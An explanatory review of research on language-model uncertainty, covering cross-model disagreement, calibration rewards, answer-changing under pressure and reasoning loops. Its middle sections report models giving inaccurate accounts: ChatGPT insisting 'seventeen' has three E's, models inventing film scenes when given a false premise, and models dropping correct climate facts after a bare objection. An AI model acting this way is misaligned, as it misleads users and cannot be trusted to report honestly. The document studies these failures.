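Other models can expose an error that one model repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a method from MIT and other institutions that needs only the text of the answers. It scores how similar two answers are in meaning, then calculates

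$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers}$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \text{average similarity between its answers and other models' answers}$$

The difference, $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$, measures disagreement between models. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its own uncertainty is zero. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that date, the total uncertainty is 0.6, all of it from disagreement.

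Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five, so both methods used ten answers. On average, total uncertainty predicted correctness better on every task, with AUROC gains of up to 0.15. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty within a model, where consistency fails to identify errors, wrong answers drew more disagreement between models than right ones.

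On SimpleQA, the method raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance. Both are larger commercial models that are now old. The method works poorly when a question has many good answers, as in summarizing an article, because the models can give different answers that are all right. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a related approach, which runs the answer through a second model and measures how low a probability that model assigns to the words.

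Neither approach can catch an error that all the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Disagreement between models may therefore become less useful for catching errors as the models improve, unless developers build them in more varied ways.

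### Rewards for calibration

If ordinary training teaches models to guess confidently, a reward for accurate confidence should reduce the problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

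$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. The average reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, a model gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. A reward for calibration alone would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but the combined reward gives that strategy zero.

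Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They used the ordinary reward for right answers in one run and the calibration reward in another. Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives had lacked this kind of direct comparison, although the experiment tests stated confidence rather than abstention.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on the others | AUROC on the others |
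|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward improved stated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since asking the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the other datasets, an error of 0.21 is a clear improvement but still large.

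Later experiments had less success. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that, with a similar reward, Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so better settings might have helped. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a likely reason. Models start with a strong tendency to state a few high figures, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model produces, so a model that almost never writes "40%" is rarely rewarded for it.

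Training can also lower a model's calibration error by shifting its stated confidence among a few common values until the average is about right, without teaching it which answers are wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that right and wrong answers still shared the same few confidence values after such training. It recommends training a separate numerical output for confidence instead of having the model write the number as text.

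*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still had the model write its confidence as a number, but replaced the reward with fine-tuning on confidence estimates that a probe had read from the model's activations. Calibration error fell to 0.031 on questions like those in training. So for Qwen3-14B, at least, the reward failed even though the model contained usable information. These training experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and frontier models may respond differently.

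## When models keep a wrong answer and when they give up a right one

The same chatbot can keep a wrong answer when challenged and also drop a right one as soon as a user objects. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google and University College London, showed this in 2025 by controlling whether a model could see its first answer when it received advice. In a later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, they again trace the behaviour to two biases with opposite effects.

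### Hiding a model's first answer

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The model first chose between two answers to a question, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers used its token probabilities to measure its confidence in each.

A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described an adviser, an invented language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx". Because the adviser was invented, the researchers could set its accuracy and its answer. The model then gave a final answer. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each.

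A human volunteer would remember the first answer, but a language model has only the text it is given, so replacing the first answer in that text hides it completely. The final answer differed from the first in 32.5% of cases when the first was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

These averages combine very different results. With opposing advice, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible. With agreeing advice or none, it never changed an answer it could see.

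"Changing its mind" is a loose description of the hidden condition, because a model cannot stick to an answer it cannot see. Without advice, it answered the question again at a temperature of 1 and, judging by the averages, gave a different answer about 12% of the time. Ordinary variation between samples therefore accounts for some of the gap between 32.5% and 13.1%, though opposing advice accounts for about four-fifths of it.

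### How much advice should change confidence

A high rate of switching is not a fault in itself, since good advice ought to change some answers. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a model has confidence *p* in option B, and an adviser with accuracy *r* picks option A, the new confidence in B should be

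$$P(\text{B is right} \mid \text{adviser picks A}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

If a model prefers answer B to answer A with a calibrated confidence of 80%, B is right in 800 of 1,000 such cases. An adviser that is right 70% of the time wrongly picks A in 240 of those 800. A is right in the other 200 cases, and the adviser picks it in 140. The adviser therefore picks A 380 times, and B is right in 240 of those cases, or 63%. When the adviser picks B, B is right in 560 of 620 cases, or 90%.

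Opposing advice should therefore lower confidence by 17 points, while agreeing advice should raise it by only 10. A model that reacts more strongly to disagreement than to agreement may be reasoning correctly, and its reaction is biased only to the extent that it exceeds these figures.

With the first answer hidden, the model changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount after opposing advice and 1.095 times after agreeing advice. If those averages applied to the example, agreement would raise confidence from 80% to 91%, and disagreement would lower it from 80% to 37%. After disagreement, the model would therefore abandon an answer that still had a 63% chance of being right.

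Ratios like these become unstable when the correct change is close to zero. The average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence is a more stable measure.

| Advice | First answer | Answer changed | Final confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.1 points too high |
| None | Visible | 0% | 21.0 points too high |
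| Agreeing | Hidden | almost 0% | 5.1 points too high |
| Agreeing | Visible | 0% | 9.0 points too high |
| Opposing | Hidden | 85.0% | 30.0 points too low |
| Opposing | Visible | 39.2% | 8.6 points too high |

When the model can see its own answer and receives opposing advice, its added confidence from seeing the answer and its overreaction to the advice partly cancel. The model ended slightly overconfident, but after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing its own answer, it still reacted to the advice twice as strongly as it should have.

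Bayes' rule also determines when the model should switch. B remains more likely than A as long as *p* is greater than *r*, so advice that is 70% accurate should overturn only answers held with less than 70% confidence. In the hidden condition, the model still switched half the time on such advice when its confidence was 96%. This switching point was 92% for advice that was 60% accurate and 77% for advice that was 50% accurate, although 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. These switching points are perhaps the clearest evidence of overweighting.

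The calculation assumes that the two models make their errors independently, although the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset. If the two models in the example were both right at once on 62% of questions, instead of the 56% that independence implies, disagreement should lower confidence only to 69%, and agreement should raise it only to 84%. In a case like this, allowing for shared errors would make the model's reaction to opposing advice look even more excessive.

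### Choice-supportive bias

Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 21 points on average, although the answer gave it no new information. The human equivalent is choice-supportive bias, in which people think better of an option once they have chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations.

To test whether the model was just copying the visible answer without reprocessing the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong number. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was not just copying. But it kept the wrong number in about a quarter of cases, even though it could answer the question perfectly.

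Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge stored in the parameters. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the answer and the facts were in the text. The model still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2% versus 33.2%).

Finally, the effect depended on who the prompt said had given the visible answer. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, the rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. Good reasoning would produce nearly the opposite pattern, because another model's answer is new evidence and should have some influence, while the model's own answer only repeats what it had already worked out. The result agrees with the finding that models correct more errors when the errors appear in a user's message.

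Kumaran and colleagues compare the bias to people's drive for self-consistency. A simpler explanation may be that chat training includes few examples of a model reversing itself, which would fit the shortage of corrections in ordinary fine-tuning data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### The letters in "seventeen"

A model can keep a wrong answer even when its own reply contains the evidence against it. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video from September in which the content creator Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answers three, though the word has four, then spells it out letter by letter and gives three again. Husk points out several times that the spelling contains four. ChatGPT eventually replies "Alright", but when Husk asks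 whether it agrees, it still answers three.

ChatGPT also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. The exchange is not evidence about GPT-6. It is also a single clip that spread because it was striking, so it cannot show how often such exchanges happen.

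It is still a clear case of doubling down. Splitting text into tokens can explain the first wrong count, but it explains the later ones less well, because the model had already written the letters separately. The model also answered each objection with another "three", which added more copies of the wrong answer to the conversation, labelled as its own. Choice-supportive bias would make the model less likely to give up such an answer, although one clip is not enough to confirm that this was the cause.

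A model can also defend a mistake that the user introduced. In QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), a researcher who tested five leading models describes asking about scenes that do not exist in films and novels. When the researcher asked ChatGPT about a reference to Hitler in *Good Will Hunting*, it confidently made one up. After going along with a false premise too readily, a model may then insist that its invention is true, even when challenged with facts.

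### Pressure over climate science

In November 2026, UNESCO and UCL published a report on how well language models explain climate change. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, describes one of its tests. Researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models then denied that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming.

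Every model gave up some of its right answers, but not all of them. Even from a starting accuracy of 88%, a 35-point fall would leave 53% of the answers right.

Of the answers that eventually changed, roughly eight in ten did so after the first objection, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). If 33 answers in 100 changed, about 26 did so at the first objection and seven later. Plain disagreement always came before fabricated evidence, and the answers that survived it were probably those in which the models had the most confidence. Plain disagreement is therefore not necessarily more persuasive than fabricated evidence.

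A bare objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, since users presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and users object to nine of the right answers and six of the ten wrong ones. Of the 15 answers that draw an objection, nine are right. An objection should therefore lower the model's confidence from 90% to 60%, which is a good reason to check the answer but not to switch. For a fact as well established as the role of carbon dioxide, confidence should start close to 100% and hardly change.

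Changes of answer that follow fabricated evidence are harder to judge. A model that cannot look up a study may be right to give it some weight, as a person would be. The changes that came at the first objection are more worrying, because the user had offered no reason.

The researchers also challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly, even though it would also keep all its wrong answers when challenged.

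The published results don't show which models were firmest, because the report gives no scores by model for this test and names only two of the 15, as Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. Illingworth therefore ran 27 conversations in late 2026, nine each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure.

None of the models changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. Dropping a correction is a milder failure than endorsing a falsehood. Nine conversations are also very few, and a model that failed a third of the time could still, by luck, have no failures in nine.

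### Fifty repetitions of a false claim

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether a model would accept a false statement if the user kept repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their three experiments with seven models, all now old. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to less obvious ones such as "All spiders are venomous to humans", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation.

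GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 0.08%, or four replies. The rate was 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and below 1.5% for each of the other four models. The true rates of agreement may be lower, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood.

Repetition did lead GPT-3.5 to affirm more of the 100 statements, from three at the first prompt to 18 at the fiftieth. In some conversations, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim, so the answer a user took away could depend on when the conversation stopped.

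In the second experiment, 33 prompts escalated from mild disagreement to insults. University of Arizona News' *Study* names DeepSeek-R1 as the most easily persuaded model, but that ranking is hard to trust because it rests mostly on the model's sarcastic replies, which the researchers could not interpret reliably.

In the third experiment, each reply in which a model had affirmed a falsehood was given back to that model as a prompt in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors. These models evidently still had the relevant knowledge and could use it again outside the original conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, but four cases are too few to show a general weakness. Because the model is very accurate, the few errors it made may also be unusually hard cases.

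The older models in the Arizona study seem to have given way much less often than the 15 in the climate test, but differences in method could easily explain this. Many of the Arizona statements were plainly absurd, and the first experiment offered no arguments for them. The Arizona rates are also averages over every reply, including the early ones, while the climate figure measures how far accuracy had fallen after repeated challenges. Neither figure is a general rate at which language models give way.

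### What makes a model more likely to give way

Whether a model gives up a right answer depends on how the user presents the disagreement as well as on its content. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that, given the same pair of conflicting answers, models were more likely to endorse the user's wrong one when it came as a reply in conversation than when they had to judge both side by side. In the side-by-side comparison, they frequently picked the right answer. Models therefore sometimes give in even though they can tell which answer is better.

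A user's objection can apparently influence a model more than its own earlier answer does, even when that answer is visible in the conversation, so this result need not conflict with choice-supportive bias. The objection here came from the user in the latest message, whereas the adviser in Kumaran's study was a third party with a stated accuracy.

Models were more likely to accept a user's challenge when it included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback also swayed them more than a formal critique did, even when the casual feedback gave no justification. Deferring to detailed reasoning could be sensible when the argument is hard to check, but that doesn't justify giving more weight to casual wording.

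A coherent argument can lead a model to give up a right answer, even without social pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) found this in tests of seven frontier models on multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. After a model answered correctly, the researchers gave it an argument for a wrong option, written either by the same model or by another.

Models are more likely to give in when their knowledge is weak. In the Arizona study, obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model changed its answer less often as its initial confidence rose. But in 2023, researchers at Ohio State University found that ChatGPT often accepted wrong arguments even when it was confident, according to Neuroscience News' *AI’s Vulnerability to Misguided Human Arguments*.

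Whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider is some evidence of whether the answer is right. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral to reconsider their answers and found that the models tended to keep right answers more often than wrong ones. The models therefore had some ability to judge their answers, but it was limited, since their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first.

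Training also affects how readily models give up an answer. Developers use human ratings to decide which replies to reward, and people may prefer replies that agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this could make models too sensitive to disagreement. They doubt that sycophancy fully explains the behavior, because a merely sycophantic model would also give too much weight to advice that agreed with its answer, and Gemma 3 barely did.

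*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning models to sound warmer. When a user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. On ordinary questions, it was 6.8 points higher. So only about four of the 11 points come from the user's false belief, and the rest come from a general loss of accuracy.

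Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes evidence that models are more likely to mirror a user's views after storing details about that user over long conversations. A model that keeps its answer after one objection in a short test might still give it up in a long discussion with a familiar user.

Models double down under nearly the opposite conditions. A model is most likely to keep its answer when that answer is visible in the conversation and labelled as its own, when its initial confidence is high, and when the contrary evidence is weak or absent. None of these conditions requires the answer to be right, so a model can keep a confident error as readily as a confident correct answer.

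### Newer models

The 2025 version of Kumaran's study found the preference for a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview as well as Gemma 3, and excessive sensitivity to opposing advice in GPT-4o. It could not test that sensitivity in o1-preview, whose token scores are not available. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. The biases seem to extend beyond questions about latitudes, because a statistical model fitted to Gemma's answers on factual questions also predicted its behaviour on school mathematics. All of these systems are well behind the models of late 2026.

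Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues partly confirmed this in June 2026, when they found that six open models gave higher confidence to answers labelled as their own. The effect varied greatly between models. When confidence was stated as a percentage, the increase was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The experiment did not test whether the models would keep those answers after receiving opposing advice.

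The climate report offers newer evidence of caving, from a wider range of models. But its researchers did not hide the models' first answers or state how reliable the user was, so its results cannot be compared with the Bayesian benchmark. The results confirm that leading models still abandon right answers under pressure, but they do not establish that the two biases in Gemma 3 are the reason.

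## How reasoning models get stuck in repetition

A model's own earlier text can make it stick to an answer when a user objects, and can also trap it in a reasoning loop without any objection. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens for each coding task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses used all their tokens before starting an answer. Of all the responses that ran out this way, 94% contained a loop. But length alone is a poor sign of looping, since 99% of the responses that produced an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning had no detected loop.

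Language models repeated themselves long before reasoning models existed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes an unsettled dispute over whether the cause is repetition in the training text or copying mechanisms that form inside the network. Two newer accounts focus on reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace loops to imperfect learning. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, describe a state that reinforces itself once a model enters it.

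### Loops in competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

The criterion is strict because mathematical writing reuses expressions for good reasons. Under a looser criterion that counted any ten-token sequence appearing ten times, the rate for one small model rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless. The table shows results under the strict criterion with greedy decoding.

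| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning they learned from reasoning written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues take the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% as evidence of errors in learning. The results by difficulty also support this explanation, since OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

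Two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." These models may have had trouble ending a response rather than doing the mathematics.

### Preferring an easy step

At many points in a chain of thought, a model can either take the next useful step or do something easy, such as restating the problem. Suppose the training data contains five equally common kinds of situation, each with a different right step. In each kind, 70% of the examples continue with the right step and 30% go back to the start.

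In 500 training examples, 100 for each of five situations, the right step appears 70 times and the reset 30 times per situation. A learner that can tell the situations apart gives the right step a probability of 70%. One that can't can only match the overall frequencies, which are 70/500 = 14% for each of the five right steps and 150/500 = 30% for the reset. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable step, the second learner resets every time, even though 70% of the training examples take the right step.

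In general, if the data resets with probability *p* and the learner confuses *n* right steps, the best it can do is

$$q_{\text{reset}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{each step}} = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Greedy decoding picks the reset whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With *p* = 0.3, this limit is 2.33, so confusing three steps is enough to cause a loop.

Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model, with 85 million parameters, to find its way through a network of points. One junction had five exits, only one of which led to the goal. The training walks used the same 70% and 30% split. With greedy decoding, the model mostly shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, although picking an exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the right exit easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

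On a problem about pairing twelve letters to form six two-letter words, OpenThinker3 1.5B similarly kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its response just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's.

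### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also loop by making the same wrong choice each time it starts again. In another version of the network task, the training walks took each of the five exits equally often and returned to the start after a dead end. The model learned nearly equal probabilities but slightly favoured one or two exits, usually the same ones on its next visit. Greedy decoding turned this small preference into a loop, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

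The model's top choice stayed the same across 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Copying its own earlier choice cannot fully explain this, because its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same across 60% of visits. When the training walks slightly favoured untried exits, the greedy loops disappeared.

OpenThinker3 1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a wrong assumption about the sums of the digits, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake five more times.

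After publishing their first version, Pipis and colleagues learned from Taehyun Kim of an error in how they had trained the small network models. They retrained the affected models, and the main conclusions held. The small models show that both mechanisms can produce loops, but they are far simpler than real reasoning and cannot show what share of real loops each mechanism causes.

### A state that reinforces itself

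Duan and colleagues studied loops with LoopBench, a set of 700 questions designed to provoke them. The questions cover seven tasks, including long division to hundreds of decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. A model is in a numerical loop when it repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens in total, and in a statement loop when it repeats one or more sentences.

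The averages below come from the published rates for each model. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the commercial ones at their default settings, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

| Type of model | Models tested | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, base | 3 | 18% | 1% |
| Open, instruction-tuned | 5 | 21% | 1% |
| Open, reasoning | 12 | 20% | 17% |
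| Commercial, reasoning off | 6 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Commercial, reasoning on | 6 | 11% | 1.5% |

Numerical loops were about equally common in all the open models, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. This fits the easy-steps explanation, because reasoning models learn from text in which restating, rechecking and starting over are common.

The numerical loop rates may count some correct answers as loops. One sample question asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a model that followed the instructions would write 700 zeros after the decimal point, which could count as a numerical loop. The benchmark's stated limit of 500 digits should have excluded this question.

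Duan and colleagues also recorded what happened inside two models, mainly a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. When the text began to repeat, the entropy of the next token fell almost to zero, meaning one token had nearly all the probability. The model's activations at a given word also became almost identical from one repetition to the next.

In statement loops, the model began repeating ideas before it repeated exact sentences. The researchers used the model's activations to sort the sentences in each response into 200 groups. Before any sentence repeated word for word, the model was cycling through the same few groups, with differently worded sentences such as "Wait, let me think differently." Words that often introduce a new attempt, including "Wait" and "But", were unusually common just before the exact repetition started. These words can also help a model correct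 an error, so their presence does not mean a loop is coming.

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next. The two models gave most of their attention to the first few tokens and the most recent 128. Once a model repeats itself, the recent tokens are all copies, which make another copy more likely. The evidence for this last step is correlational. Attention to the repeated text and confidence in repeating it rose together.

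Pipis and colleagues found the same growth in confidence and call it a catalyst for loops that begin in other ways. In one experiment, they made one in every 1,000 training examples a pure loop. The model behaved almost normally at first, but after it had looped for a while, its probability of resetting rose toward 100%.

QwQ-32B's attempts to continue its student's work on the divisibility-by-22 problem also suggest that repetition makes further repetition more likely. When it started from the first contradiction, QwQ-32B found the mistake and reached the right answer in all five greedy attempts. When it started from a later point, after the student had repeated itself many times, it got stuck in the same loop as the student in all five. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible, because errors in learning can explain why a model starts to loop, and the repeated text can explain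 why even a stronger model fails to get out.

### Detecting a loop before it starts

If meaning circles before the text does, a monitor could raise an alarm early. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to give each sentence a score $x_i$, which is higher when the model's state looks more like a loop. They then kept a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. If *r* is 0.3, ten sentences in a row with a score of 0.6 raise the total to 3.0. A single sentence with a score of 1.5 raises it to only 1.2, and four sentences with a score of 0 then bring it back to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

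Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

Those rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are much rarer than in the balanced test set. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, the detector had a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses would end in a loop. At those rates, the detector would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 228 of the other 950, so only 14% of its alarms would be right.

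A false alarm does little harm if the response to it is mild. The researchers inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. Inserting it at the early warning, instead of after the loop had begun, raised the share of responses that finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens by 2 to 8 percentage points. They did not measure whether the answers were right.

### Do larger models loop less?

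Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, but their figures contain clear trends within families, shown here at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
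| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

In the first family, total looping falls with model size, as it did on the AIME problems. In Qwen3, the total hardly changes because statement loops become rarer while numerical loops become more common. Competition problems rarely call for hundreds of decimal places, so the AIME results provide little evidence about numerical loops. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between the tasks.

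Comparing models from different families also hides the effect of size, because training affects looping so much. Two models with 8 billion parameters, both distilled from versions of DeepSeek-R1, looped on 15% and 41% of LoopBench questions, so a larger model can loop more than a smaller one that was trained better.

The decoding settings differed too. Pipis's results show the clearest size effect under greedy decoding with no repetition penalty (a penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens already in the text). Duan and colleagues used temperatures of 0.1 to 1.0 and a mild penalty for the open models. On the 2025 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B looped in only 17% of responses even at their lowest temperature, compared with 49% in Pipis's greedy test over two years of problems. One year's AIME has just 30 problems, so a single problem changes the rate by more than three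 points, which is too coarse to reveal a modest trend.

Later work mostly suggests that larger models get stuck less often on reasoning tasks. Twist and colleagues tested the three Qwen3 models on code with greedy decoding and found that the larger ones ran out of tokens much less often. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that larger models returned less often to steps they had already identified as wrong. It looked only at failed attempts at AIME problems, so the result does not simply reflect larger models solving more of them.

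Larger models don't always loop less, though. With reasoning switched on, the 31-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 4 family looped more often than the smaller ones on a set of list-making prompts. A larger model may be better at finding the next step in a proof but no better at ending a long list.

### Why a higher temperature helps

The example with five confused steps also shows what changing the temperature can and cannot do. At a temperature of 1, the reset has a probability of 30% and each confused step has a probability of 14%. The softmax formula gives the probabilities at other temperatures.

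| Temperature | Chance of a reset | Chance of the right step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 makes a long run of resets very unlikely, but it doesn't help the model distinguish the right step from the other four. With six options, counting the reset, no temperature can raise the chance of the right step above one in six, while a perfect learner would take it 70% of the time.

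Pipis and colleagues saw the same limit in a version of the network task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong exits. At a temperature of 1, their model reached the goal in 72% of cases and needed an average of 67.4 moves, while a perfect learner almost always reached it and needed an average of 24.6. They therefore call temperature a stopgap. Raising the temperature worked much better for the repeated mistakes, where the learned probabilities were only slightly wrong. Accuracy there rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

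Raising the temperature had similarly mixed results on LoopBench. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, the total loop rate fell from 92% at a temperature of 0.1 to 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. For Phi-4-reasoning, it fell from 53% to 41% and then rose to 48%, because numerical loops became more common as statement loops became rarer.

Changing the temperature may also have little effect once a loop is established. Many systems use top-*p* sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%, and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that if the loop's next token has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only token left to sample.

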